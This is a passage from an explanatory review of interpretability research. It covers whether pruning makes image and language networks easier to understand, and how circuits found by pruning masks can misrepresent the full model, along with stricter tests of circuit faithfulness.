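Other studies use attribution maps, also called saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influenced a network's answer. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (Ghosh and Batmanghelich, 2023) combined these maps with a simple classifier that predicts the answer from named concepts in the network's internal representation, and examined which concepts the classifier weighted most heavily.

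For the house sparrow, the top concepts in the unpruned network were a grey breast, black upper parts and brown as the main colour. With 23% of the weights left, they were a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. In another example, the attribution map spread from the bird to the background.

Ghosh and Batmanghelich suggest that such changes may explain why pruned networks perform worse. But accuracy on the bird images had already fallen from 84.8% to 48% when about 28% of the weights remained, so the changes could also be a result of the network failing. Some of the top concepts changed after pruning removed the first 10% of the weights, but the study doesn't show how much they would differ between two unpruned networks.

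Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, compared two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. They scored each map by how much of it fell on the object that people had outlined. One of their two scores is

relevance on the object / relevance in the whole image

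In the convolutional networks, the map scores stayed level or rose as heavy pruning reduced accuracy. With light pruning, at 15% sparsity in one network and 25.8% in the other, both accuracy and the scores improved. In the transformers, the scores generally fell along with accuracy, although those for some kinds of map stayed stable or improved.

These scores assume that a good explanation highlights the object. If a pruned network relies on the background, an accurate map would highlight the background and get a low score. Cassano and colleagues also repeated the full training schedule after every round of pruning without resetting the weights, so a heavily pruned network had trained for much longer than the unpruned one. They don't report an unpruned network trained for as long.

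Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of the original at every sparsity level up to 70%. They measured how concentrated the attribution maps were, and how quickly accuracy fell when they removed the highest-ranked pixels. A faster fall suggests that those pixels were the ones that mattered.

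By these measures, light pruning helped, but the best amount depended on the method used to make the map. For one method, the pixel-removal score was best at 20% sparsity. For the other, the score barely changed up to 20% and was best at 50% to 70%.

Suwal and colleagues also extracted groups of image patches that the network seemed to represent as a single concept. For the parachute class, the unpruned network's main concepts were mostly bright canopies against the sky. These concepts became less distinct from 30% sparsity onward, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant, including text and abstract textures. The same heavily pruned network therefore looked better by one measure and worse by another. The concept result is weaker evidence because it comes from visual inspection of one class.

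These results describe newly trained networks, because the surviving weights were reset and retrained after pruning. Without a comparison between separately trained unpruned networks, some of the differences could come from ordinary variation between training runs.

### Separating pruning from retraining

A better control is to retrain an unpruned copy in the same way as the pruned networks. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) does this for the vision transformer DeiT-III and compares the networks at five levels: weights, neurons, autoencoder features, circuits and attribution maps.

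Wanda removed 70% or 90% of the weights in the main pruned versions, which were then retrained for two passes through ImageNet's training images. The control had the same retraining but kept all its weights. The original model's accuracy was 83.7%, and retraining alone lowered it to 81.6%. After retraining, accuracy was 80.4% at 70% sparsity and 61.5% at 90%.

| Level and measure | Simpler or better if | Original | Retrained, unpruned | 70% removed | 90% removed |
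|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: modularity gap | higher | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons: separation of classes | higher | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Autoencoder features: separation of classes | higher | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Class circuits: share of nodes | lower | 15.0% | – | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Attribution maps: gain over random order | higher | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

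The modularity gap is how far a network's normalized cut lies below the average cut of its shuffled copies. It doubled at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90%, while retraining alone had no effect. The cut is a sum over 12 groups, so a gap of 1.03 means the average share of connection weight leaving a group is about 9 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies. At 70% sparsity, most of the increase came from the pattern of removed weights. When Zhang kept that pattern and shuffled only the surviving weights, the gap was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

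The neuron results show why the control matters. For each class, Zhang took the 50 neurons in the last layer with the largest estimated effect on the class's score. The scores in the table measure how reliably a neuron's activation separates images of that class from other images, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The 70% sparse model scores 0.791, which is lower than the original model (0.853) but slightly higher than the retrained control (0.773). Retraining therefore caused the loss, and pruning seems to have reversed a little of it.

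That small benefit did not appear in DeiT-B, a second vision transformer, where pruning made the neurons separate the classes less well than in the control. In 10 of 14 comparisons across the neuron, autoencoder and attribution measures on DeiT-III, retraining alone had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70%.

A separate autoencoder was trained on each model's activations, so the autoencoder results partly reflect how well each autoencoder fits its model. Between 68% and 86% of the autoencoders' features were never active.

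For language models, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) measures how many features found by an autoencoder trained before pruning also appear in one trained after it. Rare features survived much better than common ones, in every model and with both pruning methods tested. This does not contradict the finding that pruning image classifiers did the most harm on difficult and unusual images, because a feature can survive even if the model no longer uses it well. The survival of a feature also does not show that the model has become easier to understand.

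### Better maps or a more fragile network?

Zhang tested attribution maps by deleting pixels in the order each map ranked them and recording the model's confidence in its answer. A low average confidence during deletion usually counts as evidence of a good map, because it means confidence fell quickly. The average was 0.216 in the original model, 0.180 at 70% sparsity and 0.084 at 90%, so pruning seemed to improve the maps.

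But the average also fell when pixels were deleted in random order, from 0.394 in the original model to 0.317 and 0.093 in the pruned models. The map's advantage over a random order therefore shrank from 0.18 to 0.14 and then to 0.01. The pruned models lost confidence when any pixels were deleted, whether or not the map had identified the important ones. The same effect could explain part of the improvement that Suwal and colleagues found, because they also treated a faster fall in accuracy as a sign of a better map.

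The pruned models were also more sensitive to ablation. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of each model's internal activations with their averages, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy and the retrained control kept 74%. The 70% sparse models kept 50% to 55%, and the 90% sparse models kept only 1% or 2%. A pruned model can therefore be nearly as accurate as the original on ordinary images but lose much more accuracy under the same ablation, which makes ablation results harder to compare between pruned and unpruned models.

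### Circuits compared at equal fidelity

If pruning made a model's decisions simpler, each decision should depend on a smaller circuit. Zhang searched for a circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Each circuit had to reproduce whether the model would choose that class for an image, with every part of the model outside the circuit set to its average activation. There are 74,160 of these parts, or nodes, including MLP neurons, parts of attention heads and individual coordinates of the activations between them.

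A circuit can look small simply because it reproduces the model badly. Zhang therefore compared circuits at the same fidelity, meaning how well their decisions agree with the full model's. (This is weaker than faithfulness, which also requires them to reach those decisions in the same way.) The score for agreement is Cohen's κ:

κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

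Suppose a model chooses "alligator" for 10 of 100 images, and a useless circuit never chooses it. They agree on 90 images, but they would agree that often by chance, so κ is 0. Correcting for chance matters for the 90% sparse models, which often fail to choose the right class. For each class, Zhang set the target κ at the lowest value that any compared model's circuit had reached, then trimmed the other circuits until they just met it.

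At equal fidelity, the average circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the four models pruned with Wanda. The increase was small but larger than the uncertainty across classes. In a separate comparison, retraining alone increased circuit size by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. The circuits weren't more separate either, since the share of nodes that appeared in at least 90% of a model's circuits rose from 2.66% in the original to 3.11% in the 90% sparse models.

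These differences depend on how the search works. Several choices could have made pruning look helpful or harmful:

- **The order of the training images.** Showing all images of the class first made the circuits of one 90% sparse model 6.1 points larger than the original's. In a shuffled order, the difference on the same classes was 1.5 points.
- **The target.** When Zhang trained circuits on labels instead of the model's own decisions, they could learn rules the model didn't use. One test asked them to treat images of an unrelated class as the chosen class, and they did so with 92.9% accuracy on new images.
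- **Rescaling.** The rescaling that causes some self-repair also amplifies the nodes left in a circuit, so a few can do the work of many. Without a limit on this amplification, the pruned circuits looked slightly smaller than the original's, although the difference was within the margin of uncertainty.

The evidence that pruning doesn't make the circuits smaller is stronger than the evidence that it makes them larger. None of the alternative settings gave a clear decrease. But when Zhang replaced the ablated activations with values from other images instead of averages, the 90% sparse model's circuits were no longer clearly larger. They may therefore have seemed larger partly because the model is fragile under ablation.

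### Why fewer weights need not mean a simpler decision

Counted in weights, the pruned circuits are much smaller. Zhang found about a third as many weights in circuits at 70% sparsity as in the original model's, and about a ninth as many at 90%. Pruning had thinned the whole model by about as much, though:

| Model | Circuit's share of the remaining weights | Circuit's share of the original number of weights |
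|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| 70% removed | 24.2% | 7.3% |
| 90% removed | 24.9% | 2.5% |

A unit can lose most of its connections and still be active and necessary. A researcher explaining a decision then still has to work out what each unit in the circuit represents and how the units work together. Pruning has made each unit's inputs easier to list, but it hasn't reduced the number of units to explain.

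Zhang's conclusion depends on defining a simpler decision as one that uses fewer nodes and shares fewer of them with other decisions. Someone who cares mainly about tracing connections could reasonably call the pruned circuit simpler, but these circuits are still far from readable. The model's main matrices hold about 85 million weights, so a circuit that keeps 2.5% of them has roughly 2 million.

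The measures of simplicity also don't change together. Zhang checked whether classes whose circuits changed size after pruning also had larger changes in their neurons, features or attribution maps. The correlations were at most 0.15 in absolute value, and none was clearly different from zero. An improvement on one measure is therefore poor evidence that the decision has become simpler.

### Putting a circuit's weights back

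To test whether the circuits play a part in how the model recognises each class, Zhang pruned the original model to 70% sparsity without retraining. For each class, Zhang then restored the original values of some of the removed weights that connected nodes in that class's circuit in the original model. The restored weights made up about 3.6% of the weights in the model's main matrices.

Restoring the weights in a class's circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda pruning, measured by the drop in the log-probability of the right class. American alligators were the worst-affected class. Pruning had lowered accuracy on them from 92% to 48%, and restoring their circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

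Zhang compared restoring a class's own circuit with restoring equal numbers of weights from other classes' circuits or from between random nodes. Another control restored nearly as many weights from outside the circuit, in the same layers and with similar Wanda scores. None of these controls undid more than 42% of the damage, and the class's own circuit undid more than each of them in at least 98 of the 100 classes. Restoring weights chosen by their estimated importance to the class came closer but undid only 65%.

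This is good evidence that the original model's circuits contain weights that matter especially for their class, but it doesn't show that each class has one definite circuit. When Zhang ran the search twice with the images in the same order, the two circuits for a class were about the same size, but only about 65% of the nodes in either were in both. The restoration test used only circuits from the original model, so it doesn't validate the ones found in pruned models.

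The study tests only weight pruning after training, on two vision transformers trained on ImageNet with labels. Zhang chose the 100 classes by hand and tested only 20 of them on DeiT-B. The uncertainty ranges reflect variation between classes but not between repeated retraining runs. Circuit sizes also depend on the penalty for keeping nodes. On 20 classes, changing that penalty moved the original model's average circuit size from 20.6% to 7.5%, although the pruned models' circuits remained larger at each setting.

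Zhang suggests pruning fails to simplify decisions because dense training has already organised the computation before any weights are removed. Training a network with sparse weights from the start might organise the computation differently, and language models trained this way do have much smaller circuits. Training DeiT-III's architecture with sparse weights from scratch would test whether the same is true of vision transformers.

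## Does a small circuit found by pruning show how the network works?

A small circuit shows that a few parts of a network can perform a task when every other part outputs a fixed value. The full network never runs in that state, and the search for the circuit can make parts do things they don't do in the full network. A circuit is better evidence about the full network if it predicts how that network behaves on inputs not used in the search. Researchers have made such predictions for a simple task in language models trained to have very few connections. But they have also found small, readable circuits in such models that misrepresent how the full model works.

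### Learning a mask for one task

Ordinary pruning tries to preserve everything a network does. Task-specific pruning tries to preserve one behaviour, such as choosing the right pronoun. As in Csordás and colleagues' search for the weights behind each subtask, training adjusts only a mask, to minimise

task loss + λ × number of parts kept

The task loss measures the masked network's errors on examples of the task, and λ is the penalty for each part kept. Setting a part's mask to 0 ablates that part.

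Suppose one mask keeps 200 parts and has a loss of 0.05, while another keeps 30 and has a loss of 0.12. With λ = 0.0001, the totals (loss plus λ times the number of parts) are 0.07 and 0.123, so the larger circuit scores better. With λ = 0.001, they are 0.25 and 0.15, so the smaller one does. The objective depends only on size and loss, so a mask that preserves the network's original calculation scores the same as one of equal size and loss that creates a new calculation.

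Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used learned masks to find out what BERT knows about grammar. The usual method trains a small extra network on BERT's activations, but that network may learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead learned which of BERT's neurons to keep, and trained only an output layer on top. As a control, they ran the same search on copies of BERT with random weights. These are the scores out of 100:

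| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word embeddings | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Finding which word depends on which | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Finding names | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |

Word embeddings are the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. With trained embeddings and random layers, the search came within 6 points of trained BERT on parts of speech, so a high score on this task is little evidence about BERT's layers. The gaps on the other two tasks are much larger. In trained BERT, the masks also kept weights in different layers for different tasks, while in the random version the kept weights were spread evenly across the layers. The larger gaps and the differences between layers both suggest that the masks reflect something BERT had learned.

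*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a method that prunes the connections between attention heads and MLPs. It works backwards from the output, removing one connection at a time and leaving it out if the output hardly changes. ACDC recovered most of a circuit that researchers had found by hand. But testing connections one by one is slow in large models and can miss interactions between connections.

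Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learn masks for all the connections together. Their loss compares the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's, not with the right answers. A removed connection carries a realistic value instead of zero. For example, in the unfinished sentence "When Anna and Tom left, Tom thanked", where the next word should be "Anna", a removed connection carries the activation it would have had if the sentence had contained a different name.

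They applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a code model with 3.88 million such connections, on the task of judging whether a logical expression is true. A circuit with about 1,550 of the connections (0.04%) matched the full model. They found one circuit using prompts with worked examples and another using prompts with instructions, and each also performed well on the other kind of prompt. This is useful evidence because the search for each circuit used only one kind. Still, each connection links whole attention heads or MLP layers, so the circuit doesn't explain the calculations inside them.

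### Building sparsity into training

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get circuits small enough to read in full. They trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the number of nonzero weights until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. They also limited activations at certain points in the model, so that about a quarter were nonzero at each.

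Ordinary pruning removes weights from a network that learned with all of them. Gao and colleagues' models had to learn under the limit. Their circuits therefore show what a network can learn when connections are scarce, not how an ordinary network computes. (Yan and colleagues, by contrast, rewrote the matrices of finished dense models as sparse factors.)

To find the circuits, Gao and colleagues created 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they learned a mask over the model's nodes, which are individual neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

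They fixed the removed nodes at their average activation over the training text and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well.

Part of that difference may come from counting edges, since a sparse model has few edges between any group of nodes. In Zhang's pruned vision transformers, for example, class circuits had far fewer weights but no fewer nodes. Edge counting is less likely to explain the whole difference here, because a later replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks.

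With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but also made the model's predictions less accurate. Making the model wider improved this trade-off. Even so, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best dense models. The researchers also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

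### Circuits that people can read

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The sign of that value decides which mark the model writes.

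This circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. Some of the nodes mean exactly the same thing throughout the training text, but others don't. The circuit therefore explains only what these parts do on this task.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the words and symbols so far. A later attention head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets among 10 symbols, and a flat list has one among 10. The averages are 0.2 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 20 symbols, its average falls to 0.1 and the circuit closes it with one bracket, as if it were flat.

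Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full, unpruned model, which did close long nested lists with too few brackets. The failures tracked the activation of the channel that carries the average. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is stronger evidence than the circuit's low loss, because it concerned an unexpected error in the full model on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

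Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact. This greatly increased the loss on the tasks, so the model depends on these nodes and can't use others instead. It doesn't show that the nodes do the same job in the full model as in the circuit, since the full model could need them for something else.

The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple. Each took about a day and involved removing nodes that the search should have pruned. They could only partly understand the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type.

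To connect these results to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment on line endings had a weaker effect. This suggests that the sparse model's signal corresponds to something in the dense one, but they describe the results as preliminary.

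### Explaining single weights

A circuit covers one task, but the same weight may be used for many. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a short description of when each weight matters across all the kinds of text the model was trained on. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. Another language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a short piece of Python code that marks positions in a text. One rule marks the words "import" and "from".

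To score a rule, they switched the weight on only at the positions the rule marks, and calculated how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss) / (rise in loss with the weight deleted everywhere)

They then switched the weight on only at the unmarked positions and calculated the same quantity, the "inverse". The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 − inverse. The rule passes if its score is at least 0.75 and it marks no more than half of all positions. For example, suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If switching it on only where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.0002, the recovery is 0.8. If switching it on only at the other positions reduces the rise to 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.9, which is 0.8, so the rule passes if it marks no more than half of all positions.

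They tested Gao and colleagues' sparse code model, a sparse and a dense model that a researcher named Drori had trained on simple stories, and an ordinary dense model called Pythia-70m. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights with a rule that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
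| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract on the same research, reports rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the column for new text. The stricter test lowers every rate but widens the gap between sparse and dense models, because most of the dense models' apparent successes depended on which text the researchers used.

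Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule from 1.5% to only 9.6%. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models' rates stayed in the same order.

A weight may have a clear role even if the method finds no rule that describes when it matters. The rules use only a few neighbouring words or symbols, so they can't describe a weight that matters "inside a quotation" or "when the sentence is about a person". Even a successful rule doesn't describe what a weight computes. For example, a rule might show that a weight matters at the word "import" but not what the model does with that information.

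### Circuits that misrepresent the full model

In February 2026, Drori reported replicating Gao and colleagues' main experiments on three tasks in simple English. In one, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a name, and in another it had to choose between a full stop and a question mark. In the third, it had to choose "him" or "her" to continue text such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the pronoun refers to the first name.

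Sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models needed fewer, and the difference was smaller. Many of the circuits looked easy to interpret, but when Drori checked whether they matched the full model, several did not.

The first check used a nonsense task. Where the model would normally write "he" or "she", the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the full model doesn't follow the nonsense rule. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the search found the model's actual behaviour more easily, but 30 nodes is still a tiny circuit. The model probably represents whether a name is male or female, in which case the mask only had to route that information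 to the wrong words.

Some nodes also behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model. In one circuit for "him" and "her", a node was negative after female names, but in the full model it was positive after male names. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the punctuation circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. Someone who labelled these nodes from the circuit would have described the full model wrongly.

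The circuit for "he" and "she" was missing an important step. The full model has an attention head that attends from the end of the text to the name. The circuit kept part of that head but removed the part that sets how much weight each word gets, so the head weighted every word equally. The circuit still worked because the nodes that carried information were almost inactive on every word except the name.

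The clearest failure came on new inputs. Drori searched for circuits that choose between "him" and "her", using only sentences with one male and one female name. Two rules work on such sentences. One matches the pronoun to the gender of the first name, and the other chooses the opposite of the second name's gender. Both rules give "him" for "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged". If Peter replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her".

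The full model was right on 89% of the mixed sentences and 81% of those with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability when the names had the same gender. These circuits looked successful by size and loss, but they followed a rule the full model doesn't use.

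Drori mostly set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, so these failures may be more common than in the original study. They also come from small models and three simple tasks. But they show that a circuit can have low loss, few nodes and a plausible explanation and still misrepresent how the full model works.

### How the search creates new behaviour

One cause is that removed parts can cancel each other out. Suppose three parts add 3, 4 and −4 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 3. A circuit that keeps only the first part also gives 3, so the other two look irrelevant, even though removing only the second would change the total to −1 and make the answer wrong. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find many such combinations. It can also remove only one side of a cancellation, leaving a circuit that gives an answer the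 full model would never give, much as a mask can make a network with random weights perform a task.

Another cause is layer normalization, which rescales the stream by its size and also produces some self-repair. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and the stream has size 10. The scaled signal is 5/10, or 0.5. A circuit that keeps only five of those nodes adds 0.5 in total, but if removing everything else shrinks the stream to size 1, the scaled signal is still 0.5. The five nodes then appear to produce the whole signal, although they contributed only a tenth of it in the full network. Drori confirmed that the stream before the final rescaling was smaller in the pruned models.

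After each search, Gao and colleagues make another adjustment of this kind by rescaling and shifting the circuit's output scores to minimize the loss. They say it isn't clear whether this is justified in general.

The circuit's size also depends on the value that replaces a removed activation. Suppose a node is always close to 5 and later layers depend on that constant. Setting it to zero disrupts them, so the circuit may have to include the node even though it carries no information about the input. Setting it to its average keeps the constant, so the circuit can leave the node out. Even so, Drori usually found smaller circuits with zeros than with averages, possibly because zeros shrink the stream more, which amplifies the remaining nodes. With averages, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

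Using activations from an altered sentence has a different weakness. In the task of remembering a variable's type, both versions of the code use the same variable name. If a part that carries the name is removed, the activation that replaces it still carries the right name, so the circuit can leave that part out. Gao and colleagues found that this method gave small circuits that missed parts of the calculation, so they used averages instead.

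### Several circuits for one task

Even a circuit that performs perfectly may be one of many. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, about the overlap expected by chance. Each got every answer right with the network's other connections set to zero.

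Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can contain several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use. Their theoretical explanation, which resembles the subset-sum argument for random networks, is that many different sets of small contributions can add up to nearly the same result.

But the two circuits may not be independent mechanisms in the full model. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though more than 90% of the second circuit and the rest of the network were still in place. Either the few shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the network is turned off. In the latter case, the search would have created a mechanism rather than found one already in the model.

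They also found a path of three connections that got 86.7% of the answers right on its own. Deleting any one of these connections from the full model broke the path but lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the model can do the task without this path. But deleting any two lowered its accuracy to about 31%, which shows that the connections matter in combination.

Comparisons between circuits can also be misleading. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of a model to predict steps in simple logical proofs. Many attention heads had tied scores, and the overlap in heads between the two versions' circuits depended on how those ties were broken. The overlap looked high at first but fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low from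 the start, sometimes close to chance.

Another of their results supports the use of circuits. They compared the circuit for proofs that combine several rules with the circuits for the separate rules, and identified the parts found only in the first. Ablating these parts in a whole sparse model made it worse at combined proofs but left its accuracy on the separate rules mostly intact. This selective damage is better evidence of what a part does than the part's presence in a circuit.

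### Stricter tests

Researchers can keep the rescaling from amplifying a circuit by freezing the rescaling. They run the full model, save the number by which each rescaling step divides the stream, and use the same numbers in the circuit. In the example with 50 nodes, the five survivors would then give a signal of 0.05 instead of 0.5. Drori found that freezing made circuits much larger at the same loss. In the larger of two sparse models, the circuits also did better on sentences with two names of the same gender, but in the smaller model they did worse. Freezing therefore removes one cause of misleadingly small circuits, but not all of them.

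To catch cancellations, researchers can ablate a random selection of the parts outside the circuit instead of all of them. In the example with contributions of 3, 4 and −4, a random selection would sometimes remove the 4 but not the −4, and the answer would become wrong. If the parts outside the circuit don't matter, the answer should stay the same whichever of them are ablated.

A harsher version uses another optimisation process to find the selection that does the most damage. This process needs limits, because it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on each input. One limit is to use the same selection for a whole batch of inputs.

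Matching the full model's output probabilities also gives the search less freedom than matching only the right answers. Using Edge Pruning on GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined connections when the search used only the right answers, and 34% when it matched the full model's probabilities. The circuits also grew from about 320 connections to about 500. Even with 34% overlap, two circuits still differ substantially, and more consistent circuits are not necessarily faithful.

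A circuit can get answers right for the wrong reasons, so a useful test is whether it also reproduces the full model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined the circuit that researchers had found by hand for sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. On average, the circuit preserved 95.6% of the model's preference for the right name but reproduced only 15.2% of its errors. Some circuits from searches that matched the full model's probabilities had the same problem. However, one circuit for completing code documentation reproduced 69.4% of the errors.

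A comparison with random circuits is an easier test to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits did better than each of 100 random sets with the same number of connections. This shows the search found something unusual, but Drori's nonsense circuit would probably pass too, since few random sets of 30 nodes would follow the nonsense rule. Running the same search on a nonsense task or on a network with random weights is a better control.

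A stronger test of necessity is to remove the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models with circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. The second search found no compact working circuit in any of them, so the models seem to have no easily found backup. But the first circuit may have included connections that any backup circuit would also need, and another search method might have found one.

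The most demanding standard is causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs. Replacing the activation of a supposedly irrelevant part with one from any other text should make no difference. Neither should swapping two activations that supposedly mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully meet this standard, and that even the first condition was much harder to satisfy than ablation with averages.

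Drori says the replication shows a flaw in the pruning method and has little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. The search could miss a simple mechanism in a sparse model because a different circuit is smaller. Drori suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.
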